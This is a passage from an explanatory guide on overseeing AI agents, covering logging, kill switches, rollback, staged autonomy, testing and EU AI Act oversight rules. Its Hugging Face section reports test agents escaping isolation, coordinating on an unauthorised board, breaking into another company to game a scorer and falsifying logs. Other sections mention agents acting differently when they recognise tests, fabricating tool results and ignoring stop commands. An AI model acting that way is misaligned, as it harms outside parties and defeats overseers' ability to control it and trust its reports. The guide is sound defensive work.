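### Records the agent cannot alter

The Government of Canada wants every action an agent takes logged in a system the agent cannot change. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Without these limits, an agent asked to free up disk space could delete the only evidence of its own mistakes.

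A log that nobody can alter may still contain false entries. If the log stores only the agent's report that it "paid Harris Joinery", it preserves the agent's mistake. The payment service's record of the request and the bank's reply is better evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs, but here the two would agree, because the agent did what it reported. To find the fraud, an investigator also needs to know when the account on file changed, who changed it and why.

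For each use of a tool, the Government of Canada recommends logging the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent supplied. It recommends logging the actual values only where oversight, security or program integrity requires them. Omitting the values protects privacy, but the office should keep them for payments, because an entry reading "account number supplied" would not identify the account.

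Detailed logs may also expose employees' messages, passwords and suppliers' bank details to people who don't need to see them. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each group its own view of the same record. A developer might see every step, an auditor the permissions and policies in force, and Harris only the payment that concerned it. Every view would show the same reference number, so people discussing the payment could be sure they meant the same one.

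### Alerts and the stop mechanism

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering an automated safeguard or a human review. Logging an agent's actions doesn't prevent harm in this way if nobody reads the log for months.

A monitoring system can flag actions that match a fixed rule or that differ from the agent's usual behaviour. Comparing the payment with usual behaviour would probably miss the fraud, because the office often pays Harris about £3,200. A rule that flags the first payment to any recently changed account would catch it. The employee who receives the alert should phone Harris on a number the office had before the email arrived. Checking the payment against the supplier file wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the file already lists the fraudster's account.

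Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose the office makes 2,000 payments a month, two of them to fraudsters, and the rule flags both along with 2% of the rest. That makes about 42 alerts, of which 40 are false. At ten minutes per phone call, checking them all takes seven hours a month, which is worthwhile if it saves two payments of £3,200. But an employee who finds that 95% of alerts are false may stop making the calls.

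An alert at 10:01 also does little good if the employee reads it at 10:45, so the software should hold the payment when it raises the alert. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring that can trigger pauses as well as alerts, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

People also need a way to stop the whole agent. The Government of Canada tells employees to maintain a pause and disable mechanism, or "kill switch", outside the agent. Telling the agent to stop may have no effect, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw. An external mechanism can end the program, withdraw its credentials or block its connection to the bank regardless of how the model responds.

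Stopping the agent at 10:10 would not stop the payment to Harris's impostor, because the bank already has the instruction. The stop procedure must also cancel queued payments and shut down any other agents that this one has started. Before the agent restarts, someone should compare the accounting records with the bank statement. If the agent stopped after paying 12 of 31 invoices but the accounting software recorded only 11, the agent might otherwise pay the twelfth again.

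A partial stop is sometimes better than a full one. An agent that loses its permission to make payments can still match invoices to delivery notes while someone investigates. People commonly hesitate to use a stop button because it halts all work, and a partial stop avoids this problem.

The agent's named owner, or a delegate, must be responsible for using the stop mechanism. If the owner leaves without handing over responsibility, the Government of Canada wants the department to pause, reassign or deactivate the agent.

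Canada's guide illustrates how these parts fit together with an agent that drafts replies to customers. Its designers intend it only to write drafts, but some routine actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a customer's case as closed. During a surge in requests, the agent triggers such closures. The software detects the attempted change of status, pauses the agent and alerts the team, which reopens the affected cases using a step it has already tested. The software works even though nobody expected the agent to close cases that way, because it checks for the harmful result, a closed case. The example includes no error rates or costs.

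### Rollback, compensation and notification

The Government of Canada uses the term "recoverability" for the principle that people should be able to easily guide, pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state. Recoverability reduces the damage when a harmful action happens despite limits on the agent's permissions. The principle assumes that an attacker may eventually compromise an agent, its tools or its credentials, however good those limits are.

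When an action cannot be fully undone, the guide recommends previewing it and getting human approval beforehand, and having ways to correct the result afterwards, such as withdrawing it, adjusting it or notifying the people affected. One mistake may need several of these remedies.

| Remedy | What it does | After the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores the earlier state | Cancel the queued payment; put Harris's old bank details back on file |
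| Compensation | Leaves the action in place and makes up for its effects | Pay Harris £3,200 from the office's own money |
| Notification | Informs people so that they can protect themselves or correct the result | Warn the bank, Harris and other suppliers whose details changed recently |

Before 10:30, rollback alone undoes the payment. After 11:15, compensation covers Harris's loss in full but costs the office £3,200. Notification recovers nothing by itself, but it gives the bank a chance to freeze the remaining money and may prevent a second fraud.

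Retrying a task doesn't undo the harm from the first attempt, and can add to it. If the agent learns that Harris hasn't received its money and repeats the payment before anyone corrects the bank details, the fraudster gets another £3,200. Many agents retry automatically when a task fails, so the office should freeze payments to a supplier as soon as it suspects the details are wrong.

Software can also report a successful rollback while the harm continues. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a file doesn't retract a software release built from it, and that cancelling an action doesn't remove data someone has already copied. They recommend deciding before deployment whether people can reverse each type of action, pause it or compensate for it. If people can do none of these, the action needs more evidence and independent review in advance. Canada also recommends a legal review to identify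 work that agents shouldn't do because nobody can fully undo it.

The office needs to test its recovery plan under time pressure. It could have the agent send £1 to another account the office owns, then measure how long staff take to notice and cancel the payment. If they need 50 minutes and the bank holds the payment for only 30, the plan fails even though every step works. Canada suggests measuring the time to pause, the time to fix the problem and the number of cases affected. Staff should also check for themselves what they can recover, because an agent may be wrong about it, as Replit's agent was.

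### When the supplier complains

On 9 December, Harris phones to ask why nobody has paid invoice 1187. Harris never used the agent and can't see its records. A clerk looks up the invoice, finds it marked "paid" and tells Harris that the money went out a month ago. The log is accurate, but the clerk wrongly concludes that Harris was paid, because nobody has compared the account the office paid with Harris's real one.

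Contestability means that a person can challenge an action and have it reviewed or remedied. Shi and DiFranzo argue that it has to extend to people who never dealt with the agent. Regardless of who is legally liable for the loss, Harris needs three things that a general feedback form doesn't provide: a reference number that identifies the payment, a person with the authority to review it, and a remedy if the complaint is justified.

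The evidence must also still exist when someone needs it. If the office deletes its agent's logs after two weeks, they will be gone by the time Harris complains. Keeping everything forever would create a privacy problem, so Shi and DiFranzo suggest different retention periods for different types of action, and a way to preserve the relevant records once a dispute begins. An office might keep records of payments for years and records of routine searches for a month.

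Harris could have discovered the fraud much sooner if the office had sent a notice at 10:01 to the email address it had used before November. With the amount and the last digits of the account in that notice, Harris would have had 29 minutes to object. Notifying a supplier adds an independent check by the person most likely to recognise the error.

### An audit of 63 public documents

Someone choosing an agent may struggle to find out whether it has these safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo recorded how clearly 63 public documents about agents described various functions. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

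| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring and traces of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

A promise of a "human in the loop" counted as a partial description, not a clear one, unless the document specified when the person would intervene and in which actions. Independent validation required a checker that was separate from the agent or had meaningfully different evidence, so asking the same model again didn't automatically count. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery.

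The large middle column therefore consists mostly of documents that mention a safeguard without explaining how it works. Even if half of the partial descriptions of checkpoints had counted as clear, the total would have been 26, well below the 40 for tools. The one clear account of contestability came from general research on AI design and didn't describe a working agent.

The audit measures public documentation, not whether the controls exist or work. A company might have an excellent recovery system that it has never described, or describe one that fails. Research papers have little reason to explain complaints procedures, although the other 17 documents followed the same pattern. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the sample isn't representative. They also don't report having anyone else code the documents independently to check their judgments.

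The results are still useful to a buyer. A vendor's documents will probably explain what an agent can do and what it logs, but the buyer will usually have to ask which actions wait for approval, who checks the agent's results and with what evidence, what the vendor can undo and how quickly, and where an outsider can complain.

### Why monitoring weakens

Agents can act faster than people can respond. If an agent makes a payment every 20 seconds and someone takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, 30 payments go out in that time. Doubling the agent's speed doubles that number unless people also respond faster. A limit of one payment a minute would reduce the 30 payments to ten, with little delay for an office that pays a few hundred invoices a month.

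The volume of records grows too. Twenty agents that each take 300 actions a day produce 6,000 log entries, which take more than eight hours to read at five seconds each. According to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important entries hard to find. An office can use software to summarise the logs, but then has to trust the summary.

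Delegation makes it harder to see who did what. An agent may start other agents or pass work down a long chain, and its operators may not know these agents exist. Some tools act outside the part of the system that the office monitors. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, several agents working together on tasks such as approving payments produce a wrong result. Each agent handles a small part and keeps its own log, so investigators can't easily tell which one caused the error.

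A shared reference number in every log that records a payment would help reviewers reconstruct the sequence of events. Rerunning the task may not reveal it, because an agent can act differently the next time it gets the same instruction.

The difficulty increases when an agent deals with another company's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can govern all the agents in its own system, but not all those in an environment it shares with others. If the invoice agent negotiates a payment date with Harris's agent, the office can stop only its own agent and may never see the other agent's logs.

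Some of the problem lies in the models themselves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem to have joined mainly to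 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

No person directed the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. If an agent has no acceptable way to report that it failed, it may keep looking for a way to complete the task, even one that isn't allowed.

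OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had created another. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

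OpenAI already had monitors reading the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The warning in May shows that better detection would not have been enough, because someone also had to recognise what the warning meant, pass it on and have the authority to stop the tests.

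METR also found that agents had made deliberately false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents altered some logs within their reach, but that the team saw no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. The investigators could therefore rely on that source more than on any log the agents could edit, though it could still contain false results that agents had produced.

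The volume of evidence created another problem. Three investigators spent six days on site with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". The news site Semafor reports that one of these agents did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second agent suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was actually the attackers' own message board.

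The attacking agents made a similar error about authority. One recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When many agents can exchange messages, an organisation needs software that checks where permission came from, because an agent may accept permission from any other agent.

These agents were attempting hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would attack anyone. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. METR didn't investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response worked, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

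OpenAI has since clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically. Thirty minutes would be too long for an agent that makes a payment every 20 seconds, since it could make 90 payments while someone investigated. An accounts office should have its software pause payments first, then let a person decide whether to resume them.

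## Testing an agent and widening its autonomy

An accounts office should test its payment limits, approvals and stop mechanism before its agent can move money. It can run the tests on copies of its systems with a dummy bank account. If the agent passes, the office can widen its autonomy gradually as the agent builds a record on real work.

### What to test

Testing only whether an agent completes its task would miss many important failures. IMDA also recommends testing whether the agent follows policy, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs and in the right order, and how it responds to errors and unusual cases. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including monitors, input filters and human approval.

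| What to test | Test for the invoice agent | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Process past invoices with known outcomes | The agent pays a duplicate |
| Obedience to policy | Include an invoice that needs a manager's signature | It requests payment without the signature |
| Use of tools | Include two suppliers called Harris | It selects the wrong one |
| Faulty tools | Make the delivery database return nothing | It reports that the goods never arrived |
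| Hostile input | Hide an instruction in a supplier's email | It follows the instruction |
| Approvals | Request a payment when no reviewer is available | The payment goes out |
| Stop mechanism | Stop the agent halfway through a batch | A queued payment still goes out |

An agent can complete a task and still break the rules. IMDA describes a trial that Google ran with the Singapore government, in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance but often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to its reasoning logs, the agent sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had. A tester who checked only whether the form was complete would have missed this.

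Testers also have to actively look for violations. The consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at City Developments, a property company, kept information from users who had no right to see it. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirectly about forbidden subjects over several messages, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

Some tool failures are easy to miss. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that produce an error message from those that return a plausible but wrong result, such as a number that is off by 20% to 60%. If the accounting software returned £4,480 for a £3,200 invoice, the agent could notice only by checking the invoice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes made up results even after receiving an error message.

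In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, many models handled technical faults well, but 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty data. None was a complete result with a wrong number in it, so an office has to test for that separately.

Testers must also confirm that each fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the agent tried to use a removed tool in only 71% of trials. The paper excluded the other trials because counting them would have made the agents look better at coping with faults than they were.

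Test attacks should fit the agent's job. Another agent in the Google trial had to test other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. In some runs, the agent followed those instructions and visited arbitrary websites. For the invoice agent, the obvious routes for an attack are suppliers' emails and the invoices attached to them.

Before testing starts, the office should write down the results it requires. These requirements should be stricter the more autonomy and access the agent has and the more sensitive its work is. The office also needs criteria for updating and withdrawing the agent. This approach is called validated deployment.

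### What 300 clean runs prove

If the agent completes 300 independent, representative test runs without a serious failure, such as paying a fraudster, the office can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1% (the 3/*n* rule). This is because an agent with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

In an office that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would still mean ten serious failures a month. If each one sent £3,200 to a fraudster, the office would lose £32,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to reliably distinguish an agent that fails once in 150 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000.

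Smaller records prove very little. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean actions leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%. They also warn about granting many permissions, each on the basis of a separate test. If an office tested 100 agents that were all slightly too unreliable, about five would pass by luck at 95% confidence.

A single failure sharply increases the number of test runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a tester needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the office would need 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

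The office has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs after each failure until the figures look acceptable, an unreliable agent gets several chances to pass. If it repairs the agent, it should restart the count with new cases, because the repair may fix only the cases that revealed the fault.

Repeating the same cases provides less evidence than testing new ones. If the 300 runs consist of 30 invoices processed ten times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the invoice, the office has only about 30 independent cases. The upper bound is then nearly 10%.

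Repeating tests is still useful for measuring consistency. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent repeated ten difficult tasks with identical files, and three outcomes changed. An office that ran each case only once could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

### Where tests differ from real use

Benchmark tasks are often tidier than real work. *AlphaEval* (2026) points out that researchers usually build them from completed work, with clear requirements and fixed scoring. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies and keep the ambiguous requests and changing standards of the original work. The best combination of model and harness averaged only 64.41.

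Last year's invoices are a convenient test set with a similar problem. If the office paid a fraudster last year and never noticed, its records mark the invoice as correctly paid, so an agent that pays it passes the test. The records may also contain notes a clerk added when resolving a dispute, which the agent wouldn't have when a new invoice arrives. The office should remove these notes and add its own test cases, such as known types of fraud.

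*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, ranks tests by realism. A sandbox is more realistic than a set of questions. A live test system is more realistic than a sandbox because its data can change while the agent works. The most realistic test is a canary release, in which the agent does a small share of real work and people can quickly reverse its changes. IMDA also favours realistic tests but warns against giving an agent access to real tools too early.

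### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may behave more carefully in a test than in real use. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, both in chat and when they controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could have prompted both suspicion and caution. In one run, the model recognised that it was in a simulation and considered that refusing might be right, but still followed the hazardous instruction.

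Experiments that alter a model's awareness are better evidence, but their results conflict. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

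Testers can't measure whether a model recognises tests just by reading its reasoning, because it may recognise one without writing that down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

An accounts office can at least remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested. A badly scanned invoice from a plausible builder looks more like real work than a request to pay "Test Supplier Ltd" £1,000.00. Before giving the agent any power to pay, the office can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour on live invoices.

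### Widening autonomy in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them again after failures. Neither it nor IMDA sets numerical thresholds. An office that handles 1,000 invoices a month might use these:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | List what it would pay, while clerks work without seeing the list | It passes the tests before release | It tries to open data outside its limits |
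| Drafting | Prepare payments for clerks to check and submit | 300 live invoices with no serious error | A serious error, or a rise in clerks' corrections |
| Acting with approval | Send a payment once a person approves it | 1,000 drafts with no serious error; approvals, stop and recovery all work in drills | A serious error, even if the reviewer catches it, or reviewers missing planted errors |
| Acting alone on reversible tasks | Match payments to invoices and file documents | 1,000 approved actions of the same kind with no serious error; staff can undo them quickly | Minor errors above an agreed limit, or a failed attempt to undo one |

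Payments stay at the third stage because the office may be unable to recover them. The office moves a type of task forward only after hundreds of cases but moves it back after one serious error, because such an error can outweigh months of saved work.

For minor, reversible errors, withdrawing autonomy after one mistake is too strict. Suppose the office accepts an error rate of 0.2%, which averages two errors a month over 1,000 tasks. If it withdrew autonomy after two errors in a month, it would do so in about 59% of months even if the agent's error rate stayed at 0.2%. If it waited for six errors, it would do so in fewer than 2% of months at that rate, but in about 93% of months if the rate rose to 1%.

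*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes setting autonomy separately for each kind of action, such as reading, sending, spending or deleting. In an article for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. The agent can't safely delete messages on its own, but it can move them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. So the office can give an agent more autonomy by making an action reversible, without waiting for a better model.

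An agent's record under supervision can be misleading. Taneja and Weber point out that if reviewers reject the agent's bad proposals, a clean record of approved actions is evidence of the reviewers' reliability rather than the agent's. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad, and reviewers reject all 20. The 980 completed actions contain no errors, but the agent would have made 20 errors without the reviewers. The office should therefore count every rejected or corrected proposal as an error by the agent. It should also have someone else check a sample of the approved proposals, because reviewers miss some errors.

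Taneja and Weber propose letting an agent act alone after enough clean actions in a row, with the count returning to zero after each rejection. For a tolerated failure rate of 5%, they require 59. But an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually manage 59 in a row by luck, after about 392 actions on average. Because the count can restart until the agent succeeds, reaching 59 doesn't provide the 95% confidence of a test whose length the office fixed in advance.

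An organisation can also widen use by adding people, tools or systems. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own employees, low-risk systems and the agents' built-in tools. During this phase it set up central logging and tested its controls against attack. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. It also let users run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the burden on reviewers. The order of steps seems sensible, but IMDA's account of the rollout gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it how safe each step was.

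### A document agent that lost its checkpoint

Safin and Balta describe an agent that receives documents, emails and receipts at a public-sector organisation. It decides which unit should handle each item, writes a summary and emails the item to that unit. In one design, an expert reviewed the classification, the summary and the agent's written justification before the agent sent each email.

As the classifier became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected items fell low enough that the organisation no longer thought every item needed review, so it left the checkpoint out of the live system. Experts now see only the items for which the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold, and the agent sends the rest on its own. It still writes a justification for every item, so an auditor can examine its decisions later.

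Staged release should allow this kind of change, but Safin and Balta give no figures for accuracy, for either threshold, or for misdirected items after the change, so readers cannot judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The new arrangement also depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. The organisation can check this by regularly reviewing a random sample of confident decisions.

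Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because recipients can correct mistakes. A unit that receives a routine query by mistake can forward it to the right one, but forwarding confidential information doesn't undo its disclosure to the first recipient. The organisation could have kept the checkpoint for sensitive items and removed it for the rest.

### A science platform that kept its checkpoint

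*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists build and run large computations on shared computers. The platform has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes, at "approve", it acts but needs consent for riskier actions, and at "autopilot", it acts without consent.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before changing files elsewhere, partly because it might otherwise alter its own permissions. It always needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

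The platform's developers want evidence before they relax this rule, for example by letting an agent resubmit a computation it has repaired. After each failure, the software records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user reran the computation and how that run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any of this feedback for evaluation and had not moved any kind of action to "autopilot".

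Some cases were encouraging. In one, a computation to reconstruct images of a black hole failed twice. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing software and resubmitted the work, and all 55 jobs succeeded. But the developers chose the cases, and most users so far have been developers or collaborators who already knew the system. On this evidence, keeping the checkpoint was the right decision.

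The planned feedback may not be enough to remove it, because a user can truthfully report that a repair worked even if the agent first proposed three wasteful submissions that the user refused. The developers also need to record refused submissions and what they would have cost.

### When a change reopens the decision

An agent's record applies to the particular combination of model, instructions, tools, data and safeguards that produced it. A new model may interpret "clear" differently. A new tool can make a harmful sequence of actions possible, and a new data source can expose the agent to attackers. For instance, if the office lets the invoice agent read messages from a public web form, its record on emails from known suppliers is little evidence of how it will respond to those messages.

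IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, including new models and tools, changes in the business or the law, and worsening performance. It suggests a light review for minor changes to instructions and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. Even the light review should include some tests, because rewording a request without changing its meaning can alter an agent's results.

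A test can't always show whether the changed agent is good enough, so *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. If the new version must succeed on at least 85% of tasks and it succeeds on 45 out of 50, its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Because that interval includes 85%, the result is inconclusive, and the office needs more runs before it approves the change.

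Old logs can replace some of these runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays logged tasks to find the first point at which a new rule would have led to a different action. If the office lowers the agent's payment limit from £5,000 to £2,000, the log still shows what happens with payments within the new limit, but not what the agent would do after the software refused one of £3,200. The agent might ask for approval or try two payments of £1,600.

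To find out, the office can restore a sandbox to the moment before the refusal and let the agent continue. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a log of 7,200 tasks wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such rules. Rerunning only the blocked tasks led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

The method assumes that nothing else has changed. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, which makes the old log unrepresentative without the office knowing. The office should use a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and require notice of changes where it doesn't. Telling the agent about the new rule can also change its behaviour before the rule applies, so the test should give it the same instructions as the live system.

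### Why permissions should expire

Some changes trigger no review because nobody notices them. Fraudsters adopt new methods, suppliers change and the employee who understood the agent leaves. Zeltser therefore gives every grant of autonomy an end date as well as a list of events that reopen the decision. The end date is separate from the expiry of the agent's login credentials, which may last only minutes. The office could renew those credentials automatically for years without anyone asking whether the agent should still have its powers.

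When an agent's permission expires, the agent should return to an earlier stage until its named owner reviews the evidence. If the owner forgets, clerks have to approve more actions for a while. If the permission continued by default, a forgotten review could leave an unsuitable agent acting alone.

Frequent model updates make it hard to collect enough evidence. At 1,000 invoices a month, an agent would need more than two months to pass through the stages in the table. If the vendor replaced the model every two months and the office restarted testing each time, the agent would never reach the last stage. The office can avoid this by running the new version in read-only mode on the same invoices while the old one keeps processing them, as long as the vendor still supports the old version.

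## What laws and sector rules require

Few laws mention AI agents. The legal duties of an organisation that uses one depend mainly on what the agent does and whom it affects. An accounts office that lets an agent pay suppliers has to follow ordinary contract, payment and data-protection law, none of which specifically requires it to test the agent in stages or plant errors to test reviewers. If the office used the same agent to sort job applications, it would face much stricter rules.

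### Binding law, agency rules and voluntary guidance

The main binding laws for agents are the European Union's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, financial regulation, and liability statutes such as California's AB 316. Courts and regulators can enforce these laws against any organisation they cover.

Governments also make rules for their own departments. Examples include the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the criteria for agentic AI that the Australian Government has added to its technical standard for AI. A department that breaks these rules answers to its own government.

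Singapore's framework, the six cyber agencies' advice and Canada's guide to agentic AI are guidance. No regulator fines a company for ignoring them, but a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care may consider such guidance.

| Kind | Instrument | Whom it binds | Authorisation it demands | Human oversight it demands | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The provider must assess conformity before sale | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
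| Law | GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by software alone | A contract that needs it, a law or explicit consent | A person must step in on request | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Law | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same | None in most cases; stricter conditions for sensitive data | A person must step in on request | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
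| Law | UK financial regulation | Firms that carry out regulated activities | Authorisation from the regulator | Controls that suit the system's autonomy | Regulatory action; unauthorised business can be a crime |
| Law | California's AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | None | None | They cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously |
| Agency rule | Canada's directive | About 97 federal institutions | A published impact assessment, and senior approval for high-impact systems | A person makes the final decision in high-impact cases | Measures under the Financial Administration Act |
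| Agency rule | Australia's agentic AI criteria | Australian Government agencies | A person accountable for the agent's decisions | Supervision in or on the loop | The criteria set no penalty |
| Guidance | Canada's agent guide, Singapore's framework, the cyber agencies' advice | Nobody outside the issuing government | Recommended only | Recommended only | None directly |

### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

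The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act doesn't need one because agents fit two existing definitions. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and the model combined with an interface is an AI system. The Act imposes duties for both the model and the system.

Developers of the most powerful AI models must manage "systemic" risks, which could affect the EU as a whole. Whether a model belongs in this group can depend on its autonomy and use of tools. If it does belong, its developer must consider what it could do as an agent.

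The Act bans AI systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. An agent told to "reduce cancellations" might learn to do so by confusing elderly customers, even though nobody asked it to. The Commission notes that developers may need to build in safeguards against such practices. Since August 2026, developers have also had to design agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

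The main parts of the Act apply from different dates:

- 2 February 2025: the bans on manipulation and other prohibited practices;
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules;
- 2 December 2027: rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

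The EU originally planned to apply the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses in August 2026, but has delayed them. An agent that screens job applicants therefore need not meet the Act's oversight requirements for another year, although data-protection law already applies to it. The Act can also apply to a British office if people in the EU use its agent's output.

The European Commission says its thinking on agents is preliminary. Its AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating how safe and secure agents are.

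### When an agent's use makes it high-risk

The Act lists its high-risk uses in Annex III. They include recruiting and managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, grading students and running critical infrastructure. The list doesn't include agents that pay a company's suppliers or detect financial fraud. The Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its rule on credit assessment.

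An agent on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify. The exemption never covers profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone automatically), so an agent that predicts each applicant's performance would not qualify.

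This exemption is harder to rely on with an agent than with a step-by-step tool. An agent told to "get these applications ready for the interviews" might file them by date or rank them. A provider that wants the exemption should therefore use software limits to restrict the agent to filing.

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which its provider normally defines. This approach suits general-purpose agents badly, since a vendor may sell one for "office work" without mentioning recruitment. Article 25 partly addresses this. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. On a plain reading, an employer could take on these duties by regularly telling a general office agent to "rank these 200 applicants and reject the weakest". Few employers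 who do this will realise that it could make them legally responsible for the system's design.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
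- interpret the system's output correctly;
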